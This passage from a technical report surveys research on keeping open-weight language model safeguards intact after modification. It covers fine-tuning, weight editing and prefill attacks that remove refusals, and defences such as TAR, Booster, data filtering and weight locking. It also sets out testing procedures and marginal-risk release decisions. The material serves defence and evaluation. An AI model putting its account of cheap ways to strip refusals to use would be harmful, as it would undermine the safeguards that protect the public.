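The competing objectives attack did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, but the others did nearly as much, so defending against only one type would help a developer little. The suite's remaining malicious attack disturbs the model's internal activity without changing its weights. It did less harm to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, though Hossain and colleagues tried only one group of settings because each run took seven or eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack.

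The two benign types used text from books, with no harmful examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks. A defence called CRL, which trains a model to represent all harmful prompts alike so that it can't answer them in detail, lowered the benign average to 0.26 but left the malicious average at 0.85. CRL may therefore be worth using against accidental damage. The benign scores come from the most harmful of 40 settings, so typical fine-tuning on such text should do less damage.

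Very small models looked somewhat more resistant, but mainly because they gave worse answers. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). Larger models were no more resistant than mid-sized ones. In a smaller trial of harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while their 8-billion-parameter versions reached 0.81 and 0.83.

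### Training against a simulated attack

Tamper-resistant training tries to improve how a model will behave after someone has attacked it, whereas ordinary safety training improves how it behaves now. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) applies the best-known method, TAR, to both refusals and knowledge useful for making weapons.

TAR repeatedly copies the current model, runs a short fine-tuning attack on the copy and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer, and trains on ordinary text to preserve the model's general ability. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

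$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, $L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how unsafe that model is, $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how much ordinary ability the unattacked model has lost, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The average is over several kinds of attack.

In a hypothetical example, one version of a model answers 2% of harmful requests before a simulated attack and 80% after it, while another answers 5% before and 40% after. Ordinary safety training would favour the version that starts at 2%, and TAR would favour the one that ends at 40%.

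Calculating the adjustment exactly would take too much memory, because it requires tracing the effect of every original weight through every step of the attack. TAR approximates it by working out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applying that change to the original. Its simulated attacks must also be short enough to repeat many times, but a real attacker can train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

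Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later tests, including some by other groups, were less favourable. In TamperBench, the published TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama, but the TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was still about 0.76. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not lower it for two other models.

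Part of the large drop in general ability from TAR was due to answer formatting, since the published model failed to give the letter of its chosen answer to 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A more lenient grader raised its score from 18% to 24%, still far below the undefended model's. TAR's creators had also measured a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an easier test.

How long TAR lasts also depends on the attacker's learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained protected models on hazardous biology to score above 60% on the biology questions in WMDP. At the lowest of five learning rates, the TAR model had still not reached that score after 510 steps. At the other four, it reached the score after 66 to 126 steps, while an undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 10 to 30. TAR therefore delayed the attacker by roughly 50 to 100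 steps at those rates, and a tester who tried only the lowest rate would have greatly overestimated its protection.

### Defences tuned to a weak attack

Most of the other defences in TamperBench did no better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven methods, including TAR, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to under 10%, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. Four other methods left the two chat models' average harmfulness after these attacks within 0.04 of the score without a defence.

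Some of these methods were meant for weaker attackers, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a company's fine-tuning service. The weakened attack that Booster resisted so well on Qwen3-8B tested this easier case. The model saw only about 20 harmful examples, because training ran for at most 64 steps of 16 examples each and 2% of the data was harmful. Hossain and colleagues found the most damaging settings for this attack on each undefended model, tuned the defence against those settings, and then searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the defended model.

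Tuning the defences helped against the weakened attack, but no other result was as good as Booster's on Qwen3-8B. Booster lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and a variant of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The defences remained largely ineffective against the full attack, with or without tuning.

Booster's design suggests why. It adds a penalty to safety training:

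$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary safety loss, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error on harmful answers, and $\theta'$ is the model after a single harmful training step. The bracketed term measures how much that step lowers $L_{\text{harm}}$, and training is meant to find weights for which this reduction is small. The objective doesn't directly control the effect of 500 such steps.

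This is the most important result in TamperBench for a survival requirement, because the same model can pass or fail depending on how hard the testers attack it. Withstanding the weakened attack could still support a narrow claim about accidents, such as a few bad examples in a company's customer-service data. The claim would have to specify the 64 steps and the 2%, and explicitly exclude deliberate attempts to remove the safeguard.

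### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), a model often has the knowledge needed for harmful behaviour from its original training, but defences against fine-tuning assume that it learns the behaviour during the attack. Editing the weights to suppress refusals, or starting the model's answer for it, can bring out that knowledge without further training. Attackers are likely to try these methods first because they require few resources.

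The paper proposes a partial remedy that resembles TAR but simulates a different attack. It disables the model's usual refusal mechanism during safety training, so that the model learns to decline without it. Developers can add this method to an existing defence. It lowered the success rate of both direct editing and fine-tuning, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

### Keeping the knowledge out

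The best evidence for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the others, which made up 8.42% of the main training text. The other version used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly fall.

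The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues avoided relying on the standard multiple-choice format because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related scientific papers far better than models protected by circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it but had no effect on the filtered models, because such text contains none of the knowledge they lack.

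The 10,000-step figure also depends on the test. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked the strictly filtered model, it stayed below 60% for 510 steps at one learning rate but passed 60% after about 126 steps at a higher one. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two. Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap, since a model can learn to guess multiple-choice answers without learning much biology. But a developer can't quote 10,000 steps as a general property of filtering, and should report the learning rates and the test along with the number of steps.

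Filtering gave no such protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

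They also tried to go beyond keeping models ignorant by training them on false information about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best when a harmful ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it can block knowledge of biological threats but does little to reduce toxicity or willingness to help with crimes. A model needs no specialised knowledge to be toxic or to agree to help with a crime. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model easier to jailbreak after safety training, possibly because it has to recognise such text to avoid producing it.

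The table combines these findings with the survey by Casper and colleagues.

| Harm | Does filtering suit it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical knowledge across a whole field, such as biological threats | Yes | The facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents |
| Knowledge of a narrow scientific topic | Doubtful | Filtering for niche topics has not produced durable safeguards |
| Offensive hacking | Unknown | It overlaps heavily with defending computers |
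| Toxic text, or agreeing to harmful requests | No | These tendencies need no particular facts |
| Any task for which the user can supply the documents | No | The model can read what it never learned |

A developer that relies on filtering therefore still needs refusal training for most of the harms its users will notice, and filtering does not make that training harder to remove.

### Evidence from other models

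The 2026 follow-ups cover more model sizes than O'Brien and colleagues did, but no model in the follow-ups cited here is larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering held back larger models more. Another group reported the same trend up to 5 billion parameters with a related technique, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights before release. The developer also gets a version with the knowledge intact, which it can offer to trusted users.

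Results were mixed for protein language models, which read protein sequences the way a language model reads text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, their score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models gained only 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on other proteins, so the filter was selective.

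The loss was also uneven. At 3 billion parameters, one family of viruses accounted for most of it, and performance on some other families hardly changed. A specification that included only the average would hide this.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost capability. Recovery took three to six times as much compute at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, but the larger model still needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics card, or $47 to $79. By a standard estimate, this was less than half a percent of the compute used to train it. Filtering became more effective and took more compute to undo as the models grew, but whether either trend continues to models a hundred times larger is unknown.

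### Locking the weights

A more ambitious idea is to publish weights that work normally but are expensive to train further. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, define a lock by how much it multiplies the attacker's cost. For any task and any target level of performance,

$$C_{\text{locked}} \ge \kappa\, C_{\text{original}}$$

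where $C$ is the cheapest way to reach the target, in hours of graphics-card time, and $\kappa$ is greater than 1. The cost includes any failed attempts along the way. The definition also assumes that the attacker knows how the lock works.

Many simple locks fail under that assumption. For example, a developer can divide one layer's weights by a large number and multiply the next layer's by the same number. This makes training unstable without changing the model's outputs, but an attacker who inspects the weights can see the imbalance and correct it. The developer could instead look for less obvious weights that resist training, but would have to find them by training. In a small experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues, such weights existed but training never reached them.

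Their own lock relies on the fact that software running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, while software training it has to keep or recalculate them. They replaced a large part of each layer in Qwen3-0.6B with a chain of more than 140 thin layers that give nearly the same output. Running the chain adds little overhead with suitable software, but training through it is slow and unstable.

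To reach the locked model's best result, an attacker needed 4.8 times as many training tokens as with the original, and a third more computing per token. The minimum increase in cost was therefore

$$4.8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 6.4$$

Running time increased 109-fold with unoptimised software, which overstates the increase a well-equipped attacker would face. The locked model never matched the original's best result.

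The lock lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%, and it makes fine-tuning as hard for legitimate users as for attackers. It also can't stop someone with enough resources from training a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs. An attacker can also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones, with roughly the resources it took to create the lock, and then share the unlocked model with everybody.

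Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved a more general limit. Training has to take smaller steps where the loss curves steeply, so a developer can slow it by enlarging certain values in the weight matrices and compensating elsewhere, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Their version of this lock takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b and makes ordinary fine-tuning break down. But if $M$ is the largest such value in any layer, an attacker willing to make the model about $k$ times larger can reduce it to

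$$M^{1/k}$$

With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 3$, for example, it falls to 100. The resources the attacker needs grow only in proportion to $k$, so the developer has to strengthen the lock enormously to increase them moderately. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, making the lock a hundred times stronger raised the model size needed to defeat it from about 4 times that of the locked model to about 10 times. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7.

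The proof covers only locks that slow training in this way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that such locks can be useful for safety, meaning protection against accidents, but can't provide security against a capable attacker. For now, even the use against accidents is limited, because their lock also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Few developers would want that in a model they published for others to adapt.

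### What an attack really costs

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack takes about 10 hours on an H200 graphics card, or $50. Running it 40 times to find good settings would cost $2,000. When an attack costs this little, resisting it can seem pointless. O'Brien and colleagues accept much of this argument, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the skill and equipment to run several thousand.

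O'Brien and colleagues reply that the training data may cost far more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The researchers think good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help, but they say nobody yet knows how good the data would have to be.

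That reply works for filtered knowledge but not for refusals. The model already knows the answers it refuses to give, so an attacker needs only examples of compliance, which are easy to find. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 such examples for their main attacks and 64 for harmful LoRA training on the larger models. Direct editing needs even less, and a free tool has made most of the skill it used to take unnecessary. For refusals, the sceptics are largely right about deliberate attacks, though a defence may still reduce accidental damage.

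The data barrier also varies by field. Maiwald and colleagues could undo their filter for under $80 because the missing protein sequences were in a public database. Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop an attacker from getting material that anyone can download. The attacker may not even need to fine-tune, since a filtered model can use documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little in that case, because the person could read the documents directly. This argument is more convincing for their small research models than for a model that can explain the documents, combine them and correct the reader's mistakes.

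Raising the computing cost of training hardly helps when data is the main expense. Suppose the data costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and the computing costs $50. A lock that multiplied the computing cost by 6.4 would raise the total from $20,050 to $20,320, an increase of a little over 1%. If the data were free, the same lock would raise the total from $50 to $320, which might deter a casual attacker but not a determined one.

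Sharing weakens all of these barriers, because only one person has to overcome them. Thousands of models without refusals are already available to people who could not have made them. A model retrained on dangerous biology could be shared in the same way, so what matters is how hard the retraining would be for the most capable person willing to publish the result. Filtering can still reduce the number of people able to do the retraining, particularly when the missing knowledge is scattered, unpublished or hard for a non-expert to judge. A developer that relies on filtering should say which data its testers used to try to restore the knowledge, and how easily someone else could get that data.

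## Testing a release against the specification

A single failure violates a survival requirement, so testing a release means searching for a failure. A pass is strong evidence only if the search was thorough.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose modifications from every class the specification covers. Include the version people are most likely to make and the most damaging one the budget allows.
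2. Write down the budgets, limits, test questions, prompt format and scoring method before the first run.
3. Try each attack on a comparable model without the defence. If it does little damage there, the attack is faulty, and its failure against the release is no evidence of safety.
4. Search over the settings the budget leaves open, such as learning rate, batch size and the mix of data. TamperBench's automated search, with 40 combinations per attack, is a workable model.
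5. Repeat the most damaging settings with several random seeds (the numbers that determine, for instance, the order of the training examples) and keep the worst result.
6. Score harmfulness and usefulness on the same saved model, at several points in each run. An attacker can stop training at whichever point suits them.
7. Test the common sequences. Quantize the worst fine-tuned and merged models that are still useful, then score them again.
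8. Report every failure with the settings that caused it, and list any runs that crashed or that the testers left out.

For a mid-sized chat model, a first plan might look like this (the budgets are invented):

| Class | What to test | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision | The developer's own 8-bit and 4-bit files, and two popular 4-bit formats | 4 bits per weight |
| Removed parts | Two levels of pruning and one truncated version | 20% of weights, or a stated number of layers |
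| Benign fine-tuning | Five ordinary datasets, each with LoRA and with all weights | 1,000 steps |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Harmful examples, and one less direct attack | 1,000 steps |
| Merging | Ordinary fine-tunes of the release, and one uncensored partner | Partner weight of up to 0.5 |
| Distillation | Two popular small students | 50,000 answers |
| Direct edits and run time | Suppressed refusals, and answers that the tester has started | No training |
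| Sequences | Fine-tuning then quantization, and merging then quantization | The limits above, added together |

Testers are most likely to skimp on the number of random seeds. Suppose an attack succeeds in one run out of five. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing no success, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 runs.

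### Cutting the matrix

Testing benign fine-tuning alone takes 2,000 runs with five datasets, two training methods, 40 settings and five seeds. The biggest reduction comes from searching with one seed first, which takes 400 runs. Repeating the worst three settings for each pair of dataset and method with four more seeds adds 120 runs, for a total of 520. However, an attack that works one time in five will usually fail in the first round and be dropped. Running a few randomly chosen discarded settings with extra seeds shows how often that happens.

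Once a modification has broken the limit within a small budget, testers don't need to try it with a larger one, because anyone who can run 1,000 steps can also stop after 100. Testers can also score every model on 100 requests and use the full set only for borderline cases. If the limit is 25%, a model with a measured rate of 20% on 100 requests is borderline, because the margin of error is about 8 points.

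Testers can look for damaging settings on a smaller model from the same family, which costs less than using the large one. A pass on the small model isn't evidence about the large one, though, because models of different sizes have reacted very differently to the same fine-tuning data. If the money runs out before the testers get to merging, the developer should remove merging from the claim.

### Small changes that reversed the findings

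*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of how such tests go wrong. The researchers re-examined two published defences using the released weights, mostly with the kinds of fine-tuning that the defences' creators said the defences could withstand.

One defence was RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions looks like random noise. Its creators reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other was the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge of biological weapons. Its creators tested it against 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

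| What changed in the test | Original result | New result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the training examples (RepNoise) | The model resisted | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| Random seed (TAR) | Two attacks failed and one raised biology accuracy to about 45% | The worst of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks |
| Training software (both) | Attacks often failed | A standard Hugging Face tool broke both defences more consistently |
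| Learning-rate schedule (TAR) | Results varied widely between runs | The attack succeeded reliably |
| Prompt format and answer extraction (first TAR release) | Accuracy of about 25%, the same as guessing | Accuracy above 45% |

The original figures were reported honestly. They all fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found across five runs, but a single run had given a result at the reassuring end of that range. RepNoise's code presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test could not have given a different result. TAR's code switched shuffling on, but a software library it used could silently switch it off and replace the chosen seed. Testers should therefore check that two seeds produce different runs.

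Some of the attacks were also badly implemented. RepNoise's attack code trained the model on the questions and the filler that pads examples to equal length, instead of only the harmful answers. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. Using a widely used public training tool avoids mistakes like the one in the attack code, and checking for duplicates catches the overlap between test and training data.

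TAR's apparent strength against some attacks came from the first few training steps, when very large weight changes seem to have wrecked the model. Starting with smaller changes avoided this. Smaller initial changes also help preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, so a careful modifier with no bad intentions might well start this way. Knowing why a defence works helps testers choose attacks, and a test that doesn't start this way will tend to overstate the defence's strength.

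The TAR paper's main result was the mean over 28 attacks, which hid another failure. The paper had already found that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. If the other 26 left accuracy at 25% and those two raised it to 60% (invented figures), the mean would be 27.5%, and anyone planning to use LoRA would learn almost nothing from it.

Qi and colleagues also devised a check on claims of unlearning: if fine-tuning on unrelated data brings the knowledge back, the model had only hidden it. RepNoise failed this check after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and TAR failed after fine-tuning on the data its creators had used to preserve ordinary abilities. A second release of TAR had fixed the problem with prompt formats but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama refused.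 Testers who measured only hazardous knowledge would have missed both side effects.

A limited safeguard can still be useful. One proposed model for stating its limits is the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A deployer can likewise learn from a stated modification budget which changes the safeguard can withstand.

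### The safety gap

Someone judging a release also wants to know how much danger its refusals are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by testing a model before and after removing its safeguards. They multiply its accuracy $a$ on questions about hazardous subjects by the share $c$ of dangerous requests that it answers:

$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

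The accuracy questions come from WMDP and are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The dangerous requests come from a separate set of 283 questions on biological weapons.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion one, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered under 5% of the dangerous requests, and modified ones answered up to 95%. Taking 5% and 95% for both models as a simplification, the gaps are

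$$0.55 \times 0.95 - 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.495$$

$$0.85 \times 0.95 - 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.765$$

The two models look about equally safe with refusals intact, at 0.03 and 0.04. The difference appears only after refusals are removed, which is the main reason to test each model both with and without them.

The gap is a flawed limit for a specification because a model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero. As released, Llama-3.3-70B answered far more dangerous requests than its relatives, which narrowed its gap without making it safer. The specification should therefore limit the score after removal and report the gap as background. Guessing also inflates the score, because a model with no knowledge of biology still gets 25% of four-option questions right. Correcting for guessing turns 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, so the larger model's gap becomes twice the smaller one's.

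Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is only a proxy and will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also found another reason to measure usefulness in more than one way. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning lowered scores on open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, a loss that the multiple-choice scores didn't show. Direct editing removed the safeguards with almost no effect on quality.

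### Measuring the whole course of an attack

Testing only before and after fine-tuning treats a model that fails at step 50 like one that fails at step 450. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, check the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results in an integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is measured by the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability by the average score on three general tests. The published totals are below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run (the integral divided by $T$).

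Suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.7 and end with 0.3, and both keep a capability of 0.6. The product falls from 0.42 to 0.18. One model still scores 0.42 at step 400 and drops to 0.18 at step 500. The other has already dropped to 0.18 at step 100. Joining the six measurements with straight lines and averaging gives

$$\frac{0.21 + 4 \times 0.42 + 0.09}{5} = 0.396 \qquad \frac{0.21 + 4 \times 0.18 + 0.09}{5} = 0.204$$

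The model that lasted longer scores almost twice as high, though a test at the end would not have distinguished the two. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, so a single late check could happen to fall during a recovery.

Of the eleven models tested, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and a TAR-protected Llama scored lowest, at 0.145. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. That is far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, as it sometimes did in TamperBench.

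A model with no safeguard to lose can still rank well, because the integral gives a good score for low hazardous knowledge whether or not anyone removed it. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316 and a defended Llama-3-8B scored 0.321, though each test had only 100 questions and the two models had different starting points. For a survival requirement, the underlying curve is more useful than the integral because it shows roughly when the model first crossed the limit.

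### Assuming the safeguard is gone

For the most severe harms, a developer can remove the model's refusals, make the model as dangerous as possible, and measure what it can do. If that version still can't give meaningful help with a weapon, the safety claim doesn't depend on whether refusals survive modification.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. Then they trained the 120-billion-parameter model in two dangerous fields: biology, using a web browser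 and specialist data, and hacking, using a terminal and 264 practice challenges.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed o3 and, where possible, with human experts. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 trained to comply. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

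The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The released version scored zero on a set of long biology questions because it refused to answer any of them. After fine-tuning, the model passed the expert baseline of 20% on those questions but remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

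Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early, which a little extra training in hacking wouldn't fix.

The study also tested a weak form of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. Halving the text is also much milder than removing nearly every relevant document, as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers did, since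 a fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" lists reasons why a real attacker might do better than OpenAI did, including larger datasets, more elaborate tools and further training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open models. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion that the release added little.

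Thinking Machines assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small in a similar way in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of dangerous knowledge, broad misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages, as well as early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

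The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It reports that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but it published no scores for them. The published account mentions only training for compliance, which is a milder test than OpenAI's, which also tried to raise the model's ability in each field. This difference matters for a model designed for other people to customise.

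### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other models. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another one hinders attackers very little and deprives everyone else of real benefits.

The comparison depends on the two models being equally easy to use as well as equally knowledgeable. Wallace and colleagues note that how easy a model is to fine-tune or run could also matter, and test scores don't measure this. Thinking Machines calls a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

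The harder objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test of dangerous ability, and every developer follows a rule of releasing nothing more than 3 points above the current best. After five releases, the best score could be 55. Each developer could truthfully say that it added almost nothing, though nobody decided that 55 was acceptable. One careless release also permanently raises the baseline for everyone. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

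That means adding a fixed ceiling to the marginal limit and applying whichever is stricter. With a ceiling of 50, the fourth release in the example, at 52, would fail. Choosing the ceiling is the hard part because it requires judging what level of ability is dangerous in itself. A developer should make that judgement before it has a finished model it wants to ship.

The baseline for marginal risk is changing quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small, launched in November, scored 31 points on an index of general ability. That is 18 more than Inkling-Small, which came out months earlier. The index doesn't measure danger, but a marginal-risk assessment from July is already a poor guide to a release in December. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company kept the weights closed at launch and planned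 to publish them after outside safety testing finished.

### What developers report

Published test results for modified versions are still rare. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the main open-weight developers in 2025 and knew of no tests by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that involved removing safeguards. The table combines their review with the accounts of gpt-oss and Inkling.

| Model | Safety results for the model as released | Tests of modified versions |
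| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, as of 2025 | Meta reported assessing weapons risks but gave no methods or results | None known |
| Qwen2.5 | Brief results on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1, as of early 2025 | None at first, though DeepSeek later published some | None known |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Full safety evaluations in the model card | Refusals removed, then training in biology and hacking, with scores |
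| Inkling (July 2026) | Scores on public tests, and summaries of internal and outside testing | Refusals removed, with a conclusion but no scores |

Comparisons between newer models are easier to find, but they cover the models as released. Thinking Machines Lab's model card for Inkling compares it with Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All six score between 98.5% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so they look equally safe on that test alone. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, they range from 36.0% for DeepSeek's model to 78.0% for Inkling. Neither test predicts how any of the models would behave after fine-tuning.

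The same card lists 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Inkling for download but gives a single set of safety scores, without specifying which version produced them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the page for the 4-bit version, repeats the safety text. The blogger Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Modifiers can unintentionally add to the confusion. The Hugging Face user olka-fi compressed Inkling-Small from 532 gigabytes to 163 and published it as *Inkling Small MXFP4*, with the original model card reprinted in full below a description of the new file. This preserves the developer's warnings, which many modifiers drop, but any safety results in the card describe the original model rather than the compressed one. Each published result should therefore identify the exact file tested, its precision and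 any modification, so that the result stays accurate when someone copies it.

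## Deciding what to promise for each modification

Test results show how particular changes affected a model, but the developer still has to decide which changes to take responsibility for. Dombrowski and colleagues want developers to keep models safe under "foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure". No developer can currently make a model's refusals withstand a determined attacker. A specification therefore has to sort changes into three groups: those the developer can make promises about, those it can only test, and those it should expect to defeat the safeguard.

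### Four questions

What to promise for each modification depends on how common and foreseeable it is, whether a defence exists whose drawbacks are known, what preserving the model's safety would achieve when other models are available, and how severe the harm would be if that safety failed.

A developer can often foresee a modification because it saves users money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics cards needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost about $300,000 at 16 bits per weight and $200,000 at 8, so anyone who publishes a model that large knows that people will compress it. But foreseeability alone can't determine what the developer should promise, because people are just as certain to remove the model's refusals.

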